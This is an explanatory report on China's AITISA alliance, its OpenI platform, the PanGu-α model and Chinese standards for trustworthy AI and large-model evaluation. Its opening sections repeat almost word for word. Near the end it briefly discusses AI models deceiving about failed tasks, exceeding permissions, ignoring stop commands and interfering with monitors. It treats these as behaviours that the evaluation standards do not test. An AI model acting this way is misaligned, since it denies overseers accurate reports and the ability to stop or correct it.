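# AITISA: China's New Generation AI Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance

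## What is AITISA, and who founded and runs it?

The New Generation AI Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance (新一代人工智能产业技术创新战略联盟), or AITISA, is a Chinese alliance of companies, universities and research institutes that work on artificial intelligence. It drafts technical standards for the field. It also organises OpenI, an open-source community and platform for sharing AI code, data and models, and holds a trade fair for AI products in Suzhou, near Shanghai. The alliance has close ties to Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen that runs large AI computing systems and hosts OpenI.

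The alliance drafts group standards (团体标准), which are voluntary standards that a Chinese association or alliance issues itself and numbers with the prefix T/. AITISA is separate from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a larger group with a similar name. AIIA had 1,439 member organisations in early 2026, according to *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*, a bulletin from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation.

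### Industry alliances in Chinese policy

AITISA is one of the "industry alliances" (产业联盟) that Chinese governments use to coordinate research and industry. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes these alliances as platforms on which local governments, academic institutions and companies collaborate. It cites a state-affiliated research centre that counted 83 alliances in China's AI sector in 2017, 117 in 2018 and 190 in 2019.

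A government sponsor typically sets up an alliance of this kind, gives it money and other policy incentives, and supervises how it makes decisions. The sponsor may be a central ministry, a province or a city, and the benefits for members vary by place. Hangzhou gives certain research subsidies only to companies that take part in its local technology alliance. Wuhan reserves some of its AI investment subsidies for projects in which an alliance participates. Some alliances also do political work. One in Guangzhou arranged agreements between its private and state-owned members as part of a drive to bring Communist Party officials and committees into the governance of private firms. Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen, called such alliances "an important lever and vehicle for the government" in 2012 guidelines.

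The alliance format originated outside China. Chinese researchers studied similar arrangements in the United States, the European Union and Japan, and concluded that alliances work best for supporting emerging industries, encouraging basic research and setting common goals on national problems. Luong and Arnold argue that the Chinese version differs in how far the state directs it. Their detailed evidence comes from the AIIA, where state-owned enterprises and government members held nearly half of the vice-chair seats, so it is weaker evidence of the state's influence within AITISA.

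An alliance can do all of this without being a legal person, meaning a body that can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. A group of institutions can register an association, which is a legal person, or they can sign an agreement among themselves and let one member handle the money and contracts. The word "alliance" in AITISA's name doesn't show which option its members chose.

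### The 2017 plan and the alliance's founding

AITISA's name begins with the same words as the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan). The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the plan on 8 July 2017. Its stated purpose was to seize a strategic opportunity, build a first-mover advantage for China in AI and speed the country's rise as a scientific power. The plan's opening assessment describes AI as a new focus of international competition and says the leading developed countries were stepping up their efforts in core technologies, top talent and standards. Standards were therefore part of the plan's strategic case well before the first AITISA standard in this record.

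## What is AITISA, and who founded and runs it?

The New Generation AI Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance (新一代人工智能产业技术创新战略联盟), or AITISA, is a Chinese alliance of companies, universities and research institutes that work on artificial intelligence. It drafts technical standards for the field and organises OpenI, an open-source community and platform where users share AI code, data and models. It also holds a trade fair for AI products in Suzhou, near Shanghai. The alliance has close ties to Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen that runs large AI computing systems and hosts OpenI.

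AITISA drafts group standards (团体标准), which are voluntary standards that a Chinese association or alliance issues itself and numbers with the prefix T/. It is separate from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a larger group with a similar name. AIIA had 1,439 member organisations in early 2026, according to *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*, a bulletin from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation.

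### Industry alliances in Chinese policy

AITISA is one of the "industry alliances" (产业联盟) that Chinese governments use to coordinate research and industry. Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe these alliances as platforms on which local governments, academic institutions and companies collaborate. Luong and Arnold cite a state-affiliated research centre that counted 83 alliances in China's AI sector in 2017, 117 in 2018 and 190 in 2019.

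A government sponsor typically sets up an industry alliance, gives it money and other policy incentives, and supervises its decision-making. The sponsor may be a central ministry, a province or a city, and the benefits to members vary by place. Hangzhou gives certain city research subsidies only to companies that take part in its local technology alliance. Wuhan reserves some of its AI investment subsidies for projects in which an alliance participates. Some alliances also broker agreements that bring Communist Party officials and committees into the governance of their private members. One in Guangzhou arranged several such agreements between private and state-owned companies. Guangdong, the province that contains Shenzhen, has described industry alliances as "an important lever and vehicle for the government".

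The alliance format originated outside China. Chinese researchers studied similar arrangements in the United States, the European Union and Japan, and concluded that alliances work best for supporting emerging industries, encouraging basic research and setting common goals on national problems. Luong and Arnold argue that the Chinese version differs in how much the state directs it. Their most detailed evidence comes from the AIIA, where state-owned enterprises and government members held nearly half of the vice-chair seats. Because the AIIA is a separate alliance, this is weaker evidence of how much influence the state has inside AITISA.

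An alliance can do most of this without being a legal person, meaning a body that can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Its members can either register an association, which is a legal person, or sign an agreement among themselves and let one institution handle the money and contracts. The word "alliance" in the name does not show which they chose.

### The 2017 plan and the alliance's founding

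AITISA's name begins with the same words as the *新一代人工智能发展规划* (New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan), which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued on 8 July 2017. The plan's stated purpose was to seize a strategic opportunity, build a first-mover advantage for China in AI and speed the country's rise as a scientific power. Its opening assessment describes AI as a new focus of international competition, with the leading developed countries stepping up their work on core technologies, top talent and standards.

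The rest of the alliance's name also closely matches wording in the plan. In the translation that Luong and Arnold quote, the State Council called on strong domestic companies, sector organisations, research bodies and universities to found together an "AI Industry and Technology Innovation Alliance of China". Either AITISA or the AIIA may have been the direct answer to that call. A group of institutions led by four central agencies, among them the Ministry of Science and Technology, set up the AIIA in October 2017 to help carry out the plan, and a vice minister of science promised it the ministry's strong support. The plan's wording is closer to AITISA's name, but a similar name is weak evidence of who founded an organisation or on whose instructions.

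In *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System*, a set of slides for the United Nations programme AI for Good, Gao Wen (2020) of Peng Cheng Laboratory and Peking University presents OpenI as a community that AITISA organised while the state was carrying out its new generation AI strategy. The slides do not name the alliance's founders, supervising ministry, chair or secretary-general, give its founding date or legal form, or list its members. Neither do the ethical principles that the alliance endorsed in 2019 or the announcement of its 2025 trade fair.

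The alliance existed by 25 May 2019, when it endorsed those principles. Gao's timeline puts the start of OpenI in 2018, so if AITISA organised the community from the beginning, the alliance is at least that old. Its name suggests that the founders knew of the July 2017 plan, although officials and researchers may have used the phrase "new generation AI" before the State Council adopted it. A founding in 2017 or 2018 fits this evidence. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which leads the plan, would be the natural supervisor, but this is a guess based on the ministry's role, and the alliance's own material does not confirm it.

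### Working groups, officers and activities

Gao draws the alliance as one body with two wings (一体双翼). One wing consists of technical working groups, made up mainly of technical experts, for open source, standards, investment and financing, and intellectual property. The other consists of groups, made up mainly of companies, that promote AI in particular industries, including education, transport, finance and medicine. Both lists end in an ellipsis, so there were probably more groups. The slides include results from June 2021, so they show the alliance as it was in about the middle of that year.

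In the diagram, one side of the work produces standards and specifications, and the other produces software and system architecture. The diagram's labels also include "requirements" and "implementations", which suggests that companies were to bring practical needs and then try out what the experts produced. Gao gives no example of a standard that went through this cycle, so the diagram is better evidence of the intended design than of how the groups worked in practice. Still, a body that only wrote standards would have little use for an investment group. Having one fits the pattern of Chinese industry alliances, which often help steer money towards their members.

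The council, technical committee, secretariat, project and user committees, and several grades of membership shown in the slides belong to OpenI, not to the alliance. OpenI lists "alliance member" (联盟成员) as one category of participant, next to developers and volunteers, so joining the OpenI community and joining the alliance are probably separate steps.

GOTC's *Yue Yu*, a speaker page for a 2021 open-source conference, lists Yue Yu as director of the alliance's OpenI operation centre. Yu was also an associate research fellow at the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, and worked on open-source ecosystems and swarm intelligence. A researcher from a military institution was therefore running a civilian open-source platform for the alliance, though one appointment is little evidence of who directs the alliance as a whole. Gao's title slide lists his posts at the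 laboratory and at Peking University, but none at AITISA.

The alliance was still active in the summer of 2025, when it organised the seventh AI Product & Application Expo in Suzhou. PR Newswire's *2025 AI Expo Opens in Suzhou, Highlighting Innovation in AI Industry Development* (2025), a press release from the expo, gives the opening date as 30 July, while the Jiangsu provincial government's *2025 AI Product and Application Expo opens in Suzhou* (2025) gives it as 28 July. The programme included the release of three reports, on the progress of new generation AI, AI development in Chinese cities and investment trends, and awards for a start-up competition that had drawn nearly 200 teams. More than 20 companies showed over 200 technologies in an area where visitors could also buy products.

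If the fair has been held every year, it began in 2019, and Gao's timeline includes an AI expo in Suzhou that year. He says one expo in the series drew more than 30,000 visitors and 8 million online views. These are promoters' figures, but the range of events shows that the alliance brings companies, investors and local officials together as well as writing technical documents.

### The endorsement of the Beijing AI Principles

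On 25 May 2019 the alliance endorsed the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), a list of fifteen principles for developing, using and governing AI. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, led the release. Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institutes of automation and computing technology endorsed the text the same day. The English text omits "New Generation" from the alliance's name but gives the acronym AITISA, so it almost certainly refers to the same body.

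Seven of the principles concern research and development. Developers should consider the ethical, legal and social effects of their products and take concrete action to reduce the risks. They should respect privacy, dignity, freedom and autonomy, and keep making their systems more robust, reliable and controllable. The principle headed "Be Ethical" reads most like a technical standard. Under it, developers should make systems as fair as possible, reduce discrimination and bias, and make systems more transparent, explainable, predictable, traceable and auditable. Another principle encourages open AI platforms as a way to avoid monopolies over data and platforms. AITISA had a direct interest in this principle because it was already building OpenI.

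Of the remaining eight, three deal with use, including informed consent and ways for people to withdraw their data or leave a service when something unexpected happens. The other five deal with governance. They advise caution towards applications that could have very large effects on employment, call for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race", and encourage continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning systems that would match or far exceed human abilities across most kinds of thinking.

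*Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, lists BAAI, the two universities, the two institutes and "an AI industrial league involving firms like Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent", but does not name AITISA. All the other organisations on that list also appear in the Principles' account of the release, where AITISA is the only industry alliance. AITISA is therefore very likely the league Xinhua meant, which would make the three companies participants in it by 2019.

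The match is not conclusive. The list of endorsers in the Principles ends with "etc.", and all three companies also appear among the AIIA's members in Luong and Arnold's data. Xinhua also reported that all of these organisations "jointly" unveiled the text, whereas the Principles list BAAI as leading the release and the others as endorsing it. AITISA's documented role is the smaller one of endorser, and neither account credits it with drafting the text.

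Endorsement committed the alliance to very little. The drafters proposed the text "as an initiative", and it describes what people should do and what society should encourage. It contains no deadlines, reporting duties, penalties or procedure for checking whether an endorser has changed its conduct. The alliance's endorsement also did not amount to a signature by each member, and a company in AITISA could go on as before without breaching anything in the document. The closest thing to a next step is a principle called "Subdivision and Implementation", which calls for more specific and detailed guidelines in the different fields that use AI. AITISA drafts standards, so it is well placed to write such guidelines, but the endorsement did not oblige it to do so.

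## How do AITISA, Peng Cheng Laboratory and OpenI work together?

AITISA organises the people behind OpenI and, at least in 2021, ran it day to day through an operation centre. Peng Cheng Laboratory supplies the computers. Huawei also plays a large part, because it makes the processors in the laboratory's main machines and the software framework that many OpenI projects use.

### Who does what

Besides its committees and grades of membership, OpenI has its own charter and open-source licence, according to Gao. New projects go through approval, incubation and graduation. In 2020 the community began a three-year scheme, worth at least 10 million yuan, to reward developers. Gao does not say who paid for it.

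OpenI started at Peng Cheng Laboratory, and its web pages are on the laboratory's internet domain. The laboratory also built Cloud Brain (鹏城云脑), a series of large AI computers. Cloud Brain II has 4,096 Huawei Ascend 910 processors. Each can perform up to 256 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so together they can perform up to about 10^18 operations a second, or 1,000 petaflops. OpenI offers computing to its users for free, so the laboratory, other centres that lend machines, or the governments that fund them must pay for it.

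In July 2026 Cloud Brain won a first-class national prize for scientific and technological progress. *2025年度国家科学技术奖揭晓，广东这些高校和单位传捷报！* (Zhong et al., 2026) lists the laboratory's partners as Huawei, Peking University, Tsinghua University, the speech-technology company iFlytek and China's three big telecoms operators. It does not list AITISA, which is consistent with the alliance organising people while the laboratory builds machines.

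Gao gives examples of community events that brought the two sides together. For a national open-source software competition, the laboratory planned to lend more than 80 petaflops of Cloud Brain II's computing power to over 5,000 contestants. At three development sessions in 2021, participants adapted more than 70 models to MindSpore, Huawei's framework for building and training neural networks. These made up over 60% of the adapted models in MindSpore's public collection. Huawei stood to gain from this work. Gao includes a plan to attract developers through AITISA and OpenI events and spread Huawei Cloud's technical influence.

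GOTC listed Yue Yu as the operation centre's director in 2021. The paper on PanGu-α, the laboratory's best-known language model, also lists an author named Yue Yu, so the director probably worked on the models as well as the platform.

The laboratory was still keeping its side of the arrangement in July 2026, when outside users had 70% of Cloud Brain II's machine time, according to Nanfang Daily (南方日报), in *首次斩获两个一等奖！广东牵头14项成果获国家科学技术奖* (2026). It is less certain whether AITISA was keeping its side. The alliance was still active in 2025, but public records don't show who has run the operation centre since 2021 or whether it still belongs to the alliance.

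### From upload to training run

OpenI's developers built the platform on Gitea, open-source software that lets an organisation run its own code-hosting site, similar to GitHub. According to OpenI's project description, they added storage for large datasets and a connection to AI computers, among other features. The platform keeps a project's code, data, trained models and software environment in one place.

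One OpenI sample project for beginners is a program that distinguishes pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. A user who wanted to build something similar would open a project and upload the code, and the platform would keep a history of every change. The user would then attach a dataset, in this case pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images. Other members of the project can help clean the data, and the owner can make it public.

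Next the user starts a debugging task on Cloud Brain to find errors in the code. The sample runs on PyTorch, an American framework that does the same job as MindSpore. Once the code works, the user starts the full training task, then measures how often the finished model labels pictures correctly. OpenI's *Explore Better AI*, the platform's home page, explains that users can link each model to the version of the code that produced it, so they can go back, change something and compare results. They can also save and reuse the software environment.

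The hardware affects how much work this takes. An undated copy of OpenI's home page offers Nvidia V100 or Huawei Ascend processors, with a separate application for larger jobs. Code written for Nvidia processors often needs changes before it runs well on Ascend. For example, one OpenI project moved Meta's Llama model from PyTorch to MindSpore and aimed to get the same outputs from both.

Users can also reach machines outside the laboratory through the China Computing Net (C²NET), which links AI computing, supercomputing and data centres around the country. Nanfang Daily describes Cloud Brain as the network's central hub. Institutions that share machines in this way run strangers' code inside their private networks. Since January 2024, OpenI's user agreement has banned tools that open a tunnel into these private networks from outside.

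### PanGu-α, the 2021 example

A team drawn mainly from the laboratory and Huawei built PanGu-α and described it in April 2021. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) noted in *PanGu-α* that OpenAI gave only limited access to GPT-3 and had trained it mainly on English. They wanted a very large Chinese model that would support public research.

PanGu-α predicts the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise

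$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(x_n \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{n-1}; \theta)$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token at position n. The team also added a final "query layer", which feeds in the position of the next token to draw out a prediction for it.

The team gathered nearly 80 terabytes of raw text and kept 1.1 terabytes. They removed web pages that were less than 60% Chinese, were shorter than 150 characters, or contained more than three of 724 "sensitive words". They then used classifiers to filter out spam and poor writing, and finally removed near-duplicates.

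The largest of the three versions has 207 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 414 gigabytes, far more than one processor of the time could hold. The team therefore spread the training over 2,048 Ascend 910 processors, half the number in Cloud Brain II. MindSpore divided the job by batches of text and by layers of the network, and also split single calculations between processors.

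At the time of the report, the team had opened only the MindSpore tools for this kind of training. They had not decided whether to release the model or offer it as an online service, and were still assessing how much of the data they could legally share. Gao later marked PanGu-α's data, code, model and service as open, and called it the first full release of code, model and corpus. He did not give licence terms or say how much of the 1.1 terabytes the release contained.

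Gao also compares the smallest version of PanGu-α, with 2.6 billion parameters, with CPM, a model of the same size from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. PanGu-α did better on 11 of 16 tasks with no worked examples in the prompt, on 12 with one example and on 13 with a few. It is hard to judge the quality of the 207-billion-parameter version from these results, and Zeng and colleagues left that version out of their own tests of this kind.

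The release of PanGu-α led to further work. By April 2024, OpenI hosted the model's code, a version for Nvidia-type processors and a toolkit that included an enhanced model and a multilingual one. Other developers had compressed the 13-billion-parameter version to run on one processor card instead of eight. By then, the main PanGu-α project had not been updated for about six months.

### What the platform hosts now

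OpenI's later projects include its copy of PengCheng.Mind, a 201-billion-parameter language model from the laboratory. The electronics company TCL has contributed software that finds defects in factory products. Another project, HiStar, supports federated learning, a way to train one model across several sites without pooling their data.

The home page had no totals for users or projects in May 2025, so the best available counts are Gao's from about mid-2021. They cover iHub, a companion code-hosting site named after the laboratory. Gao compares iHub to an open market and OpenI to a boutique that selects for quality.

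| Measure | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects on iHub | more than 26,000 | about mid-2021 | Gao |
| Contributors to iHub | more than 1,500 | about mid-2021 | Gao |
| Open datasets | 516 | about mid-2021 | Gao |
| First Cloud Brain | 100 petaflops | 2018 | Nanfang Daily |
| Cloud Brain II | 1,000 petaflops | 2020 | Nanfang Daily |
| Cloud Brain III | 16,000 petaflops when complete | planned for 2026 | Nanfang Daily |
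| C²NET | over 40 clusters in more than 20 cities | July 2026 | Nanfang Daily |

The project count overstates how active the community was. Gao also reports 20,000 mirrors, which are copies of code maintained elsewhere, so original projects were probably a minority. The computing figures are more reliable, but they measure the machines' capacity, not how much of it OpenI's users receive. Nanfang Daily reports that Cloud Brain II has supported the training of nearly a thousand Chinese AI models, and Zhong and colleagues put the number above a thousand. Neither report gives the share of those models trained through OpenI.

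### Gao's case for sharing

Gao argues that an AI community needs enough computing power to train large models, plenty of data with protection for its owners, and open models that others can build on. Data is the hardest of these to share, because hospitals, banks and city governments hold records they cannot publish.

His solution is to bring the program to the data. A city deposits its records on a trusted platform. An outside developer gets only sample or substitute data to write and debug a program with. The platform then runs the program on the full records in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems, and reviewers check the output. The developer receives a trained model or another result but never sees the records.

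The final check is the weak point. Gao himself lists the risk that someone will smuggle raw data out inside the results. This is hard to rule out when the result is a trained model, which can memorise parts of its training data. Publishing the model, as Gao recommends, adds to the risk because anyone can then probe it. PanGu-α did little to test the check, because its text came from web pages, books, news, encyclopedias and public datasets.

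### How far OpenI matters

In *Suggestions on Building China's Artificial Intelligence Open Source Innovation Ecosystem*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences still found large gaps in the country's open-source AI. Chinese developers relied heavily on GitHub and on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models. People in China could no longer reach Hugging Face directly, and GitHub had previously restricted developers in Iran and Syria. Chinese companies seldom released training data with their open models. Many projects depended on donations, public money or corporate sponsorship, and institutions gave too little support to open-source work when they assessed their staff.

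OpenI deals with part of this. It gives developers a Chinese platform for hosting code, and PanGu-α's team at least tried to open its data. OpenI still uses foreign software such as PyTorch, but a Chinese institution can keep running its own copy of an open-source program, whereas GitHub can close an account.

Long and colleagues nevertheless concluded that China lacked a major facility for open-source AI that was professional, neutral and open to the world. Their policy article does not mention OpenI. The article is short, so the omission is weak evidence, but they would probably have discussed OpenI if they thought it filled that role. OpenI's ties to a state laboratory and to Huawei also make it hard to present as neutral.

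Companies now release the leading Chinese open models. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) point to DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi models and Alibaba, which released more than 100 models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024. DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for V3 and R1, so these models did not need the Ascend hardware that OpenI promotes. Jin and colleagues also found that, around major US policy changes, copying of China-linked language-model projects on GitHub rose by 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American projects. Their figures don't measure how much activity moved to OpenI, but GitHub clearly remained important to Chinese developers.

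OpenI also has state-backed competitors. The national supercomputing internet, a marketplace for computing power and software, had served over a million users by the end of 2025, according to Yang's *国产算力,撑起AI产业脊梁*. China Mobile leads another platform, the Huanxin Community (焕新社区), which launched in July 2025 with 274 open models and more than 2,000 Chinese-made processor cards, according to Yang's *国家级AI平台“焕新社区”发布* (2025). The Zhongguancun Artificial Intelligence Open Source Alliance launched at a forum in Beijing in March 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *'AI Theme Day' Starts as Part of 2026 ZGC Forum Annual Conference* (2026).

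OpenI is probably most useful to students and small research groups. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, 2025) estimates that training a large general model from scratch takes a cluster of about 10,000 processor cards. Centres with around 100 petaflops are enough to adapt models of roughly ten billion parameters or fewer. The academy also found that use of computing centres varied widely, and it was particularly concerned about those built by local governments and state-owned companies. A free service that sends small jobs to spare machines could help both small users and underused centres, though OpenI would have to publish usage figures to show that it does.

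The laboratory has probably had more effect through its hardware than through OpenI. *国产智算系统研制取得重大创新* (Shenzhen Special Zone Daily, 2026) reports that the Cloud Brain project guided the construction of 25 computing centres and supports more than half of China's large models. The article celebrates the project's national prize, so these figures may be too high. Even so, developers at those centres don't need an OpenI account to use models that OpenI's volunteers adapted to Ascend processors.

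## What do its standards on trustworthy AI, large-model evaluation and open-source AI require?

Web searches found no full text, draft or title of an AITISA standard on trustworthy AI, large-model evaluation or open-source AI. The alliance may still have written some. They could be in the T/AI series of the Zhongguancun audiovisual industry alliance (中关村视听产业技术创新联盟), a separate group, but a link between that series and AITISA is unconfirmed.

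AITISA's requirements on these subjects are therefore unknown. Other Chinese bodies have published detailed standards on trustworthy AI and large-model evaluation, and several of AITISA's partners helped write the national standard on evaluation. Any AITISA standard would have to add something to these.

### Trustworthy AI

The *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 edition)* (2021), a Chinese planning document translated by CSET, lists a trustworthiness specification for computer vision among the standards "to be developed".

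A broader group standard, T/CFEII 0019-2024, followed on 22 July 2024, published by CFEII, an electronics and information industry federation. *Guidelines on security and trustworthy management of artificial intelligence integrated applications* (2024) covers the design, development, use and retirement of AI systems. AITISA is not among the listed drafters, which include a national research centre for industrial information security (listed first), Tsinghua University's public policy school, Baidu, SenseTime and an innovation centre for Huawei's Ascend processors.

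The guidelines define trustworthiness as a system's ability to meet its stakeholders' expectations in a way that others can verify. They divide it into twelve principles and suggest checks for most of them.

| Principle | What developers should do | How they should check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Use complete, unbiased data and treat no group unfairly | In-house and third-party tests before launch |
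| Transparency | Show how the system uses data and reaches decisions | Disclosure, but no test |
| Explainability | Express the reasons for a result in terms people can understand | Tests before deployment, such as changing an input and observing the effect |
| Privacy | Protect personal data and people's right to know and choose | Regular compliance reviews |
| Traceability | Keep records of data sources, operations and settings | Regular document reviews |
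| Accountability | Make clear who is responsible at each stage | No test |
| Security | Protect against attacks, leaks and unauthorised access | Simulated attacks, code audits and vulnerability scans |
| Accuracy | Verify results in several environments | In-house or third-party tests before launch |
| Robustness | Keep performance stable despite noise, faults or attacks | Tests with noise, faults and deliberately misleading inputs |
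| Controllability | Let people guide, supervise and override the system | No test |
| Harmlessness | Avoid harm to people, society and the environment | Tests for sensitive, false or unethical output |
| Sustainability | Reduce the environmental impact | An assessment in advance |

None of these tests has a numerical pass mark. For fairness, the differences in a model's output must fall within an "acceptable range", which the guidelines don't define. One bank could allow a gap of two percentage points between the loan approval rates of men and women, another could allow ten, and both could claim to follow the guidelines. CFEII planned two companion standards for assessing AI systems and the organisations behind them, which may contain the scoring rules.

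The guidelines are more specific about how a developer should organise its work. The people who review a project's risks should be independent of those who build and deploy the model. Developers should record the training data, settings and test results for each version of a model. They should repeat the reliability and harmlessness tests after retraining or any other major change. Even without a pass mark, an outside auditor could check whether a developer had done most of this.

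One clause says that developers should regularly carry out value alignment, which is training that brings a model's behaviour into line with human values. They should use methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. The clause also calls for testing, but gives no measure of success. Good test results would show that a model can produce the answers its trainers want, but would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in situations they didn't anticipate.

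To guard against loss of control, the guidelines say that people should take part in a system's decisions throughout or at key stages, and that the system should have an emergency stop. Developers should also hold emergency drills and immediately shut down any system whose risks exceed what they can tolerate. But the guidelines don't define loss of control or describe how to test the emergency stop. A stop button is probably enough for a factory camera that starts rejecting every part, but it may not be enough for an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that has already started programs on other computers.

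### The national standard for evaluating large models

The most detailed text on evaluation is GB/T 45288.2-2025, a recommended national standard published and effective on 28 February 2025. According to the introduction to the Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model—Part 2* (2025), the standard was written because organisations in China and abroad had produced more than a hundred large-model products and leaderboards, and users had trouble judging what the products could do.

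The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) heads a long list of drafters that also includes Peng Cheng Laboratory, Huawei Cloud, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. AITISA is not on the list, so its closest partner could influence the national rules without going through the alliance.

The standard covers 46 tasks. Thirty test understanding, for example by asking a model to classify text, reason about cause and effect, find objects in a picture or answer questions about a video. The other 16 test generation, including summaries, translations, computer code, images and speech. Testers choose tasks according to the kind of model. They first give a text model 12 basic tasks and, if it passes, five harder ones: understanding long texts, mathematics, understanding code, writing code and producing structured data. The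 standard doesn't set a passing score.

The mathematics topics are arithmetic, algebra, geometry, everyday word problems and statistics. Testers may add others, but a test limited to these topics would probably not distinguish between today's strongest models. The standard also seems to contain a drafting error. A summary table defines "text expansion" as adding detail to an existing text and "text continuation" as writing on from a title or abstract, but the detailed clauses swap the two definitions. Two laboratories could therefore both follow the standard and test different skills under the same name.

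### Test data and scoring

Testers need at least 200 test items for each ability. They must respect privacy rules when they collect data, cover a range of situations, and label the items according to a separate national standard. They should also combine public datasets with their own and update the data regularly, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. But the standard doesn't include a check for whether a model has already seen the questions, which is a risk with public datasets.

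To score the answers, a program can compare them with reference answers, trained people can rate them, or another large model can score them. If a model does the scoring, testers must write clear scoring rules for it and have people review the process. Testers run the whole set three times and report the average.

For many understanding tasks the score is accuracy, the share of items that the model gets right. Suppose that testers show a model 200 traffic videos, of which 20 contain an accident. The model correctly flags 16 of the 20, misses four, and raises eight false alarms among the other 180. It has then classified 188 videos correctly:

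$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{16 + 172}{200} = 94\%$$

This looks good, but a system that never raised an alarm would score 90%. The standard warns that accuracy is unreliable when one category is much larger than the other. It therefore also defines recall, the share of real accidents that the model finds, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. The F1 score combines the two:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{16}{20} = 80\% \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{16}{24} \approx 67\%$$

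$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}} \approx 73\%$$

A system that never raises an alarm has a recall of zero. For detecting abnormal behaviour, testers should also measure response times and false alarms.

The minimum of 200 items limits how finely the test can rank models. If a model gets 85% of 200 questions right, the standard error is

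$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{200}} \approx 2.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

so its accuracy on a much larger set of similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 90%. Running the test three times doesn't solve this. The repeats average out random variation in the model's answers, but the questions stay the same. A lead of two or three points on one ability is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another, and a careful tester would use many more items.

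Translations need a different measure because a sentence can have several good translations. The standard uses BLEU, which counts how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a reference translation and lowers the score if the translation is too short. BLEU takes little computation, but a correct translation can score poorly if its wording differs from the reference.

### How far the scores measure safety

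The national standard addresses safety mainly through human ratings. Raters give each answer an overall score from one to five, then score it on relevance, completeness, usefulness, coherence, consistency, instruction-following, truthfulness and harmfulness. These ratings are in an appendix labelled "informative", meaning it offers guidance but adds no requirements.

Harmful content on the harmfulness scale includes bias, violence, discrimination, breaches of law or basic ethics, and anything that conflicts with China's "core socialist values". A model earns five points if it firmly refuses every potentially harmful request and gives no indirect help, and one point if it fails to refuse most of them. Because the scale covers political conformity as well as physical danger, a low score doesn't show which was the problem.

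That scale is hard to apply. Its levels describe how a model behaves across many requests, but raters use it to score one answer at a time. They then average the scores, which can hide rare but serious failures. A model that gets five points on 190 requests and one point on the other ten averages 4.8 out of 5, even if those ten answers include working instructions for a weapon. Reporting the worst answers, or the share of dangerous requests the model helped with, would be more useful to someone deciding whether to release the model.

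The truthfulness rating is the closest thing in the standard to a test for deception, but raters compare an answer with known facts, so a model loses marks for a false statement whatever the cause. To test for deception, an evaluator would need to know what information the model had. For example, the evaluator could give a model a coding task, show it that its program had failed, and check whether it reported the failure. The consistency rating doesn't test for deception either, because a model can give the same misleading answer every time.

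The standard also has no test for loss of control. One task measures whether a model can break a complex job into steps and order them sensibly, but testers score the plan and don't watch the model carry it out. They don't check whether the model stays within its permissions, stops when told to or interferes with people monitoring it. CFEII's guidelines do call for an emergency stop and human oversight. A developer that followed both documents would have a stop procedure and ability scores, but no evidence about whether the model would try to get around the procedure.

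This gap matters more as companies give AI systems more to do. In May 2026, China Daily reported on a newer Chinese guidance document for AI that Tsinghua University, CESI, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft. Its principles include risk control, transparency, privacy, and "controllability and trustworthiness". Fan Kefeng, CESI's vice-president, said AI was moving beyond generating content into helping with decisions and interactive control, and pointed to the emergence of agents. CESI also led the drafting of the 2025 evaluation standard, which mostly tests content generation.

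### Other standards for evaluating large models

At least two Chinese associations published group standards on the same subject in 2025. The Internet Society of China issued T/ISC 0076-2025 on 14 March, two weeks after the national standard. Its *Artificial intelligence—Technical requirements and testing methods for large-scale pre-trained model* (2025) took effect a month later.

The China Electronics Standardization Association (CESA) issued T/CESA 1436.1-2025, a standard on language models. It sets out abilities, tasks, metrics and methods for testing organisations, according to CESA's *13 项团体标准编号、名称、主要内容等一览表* (2025), a list of new standards with short descriptions. The list also includes separate standards for large models in the power industry, basic education, and finance and tax. The power industry standard covers five kinds of model, including language, vision and time-series models,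 and suggests that testers could start with language and vision.

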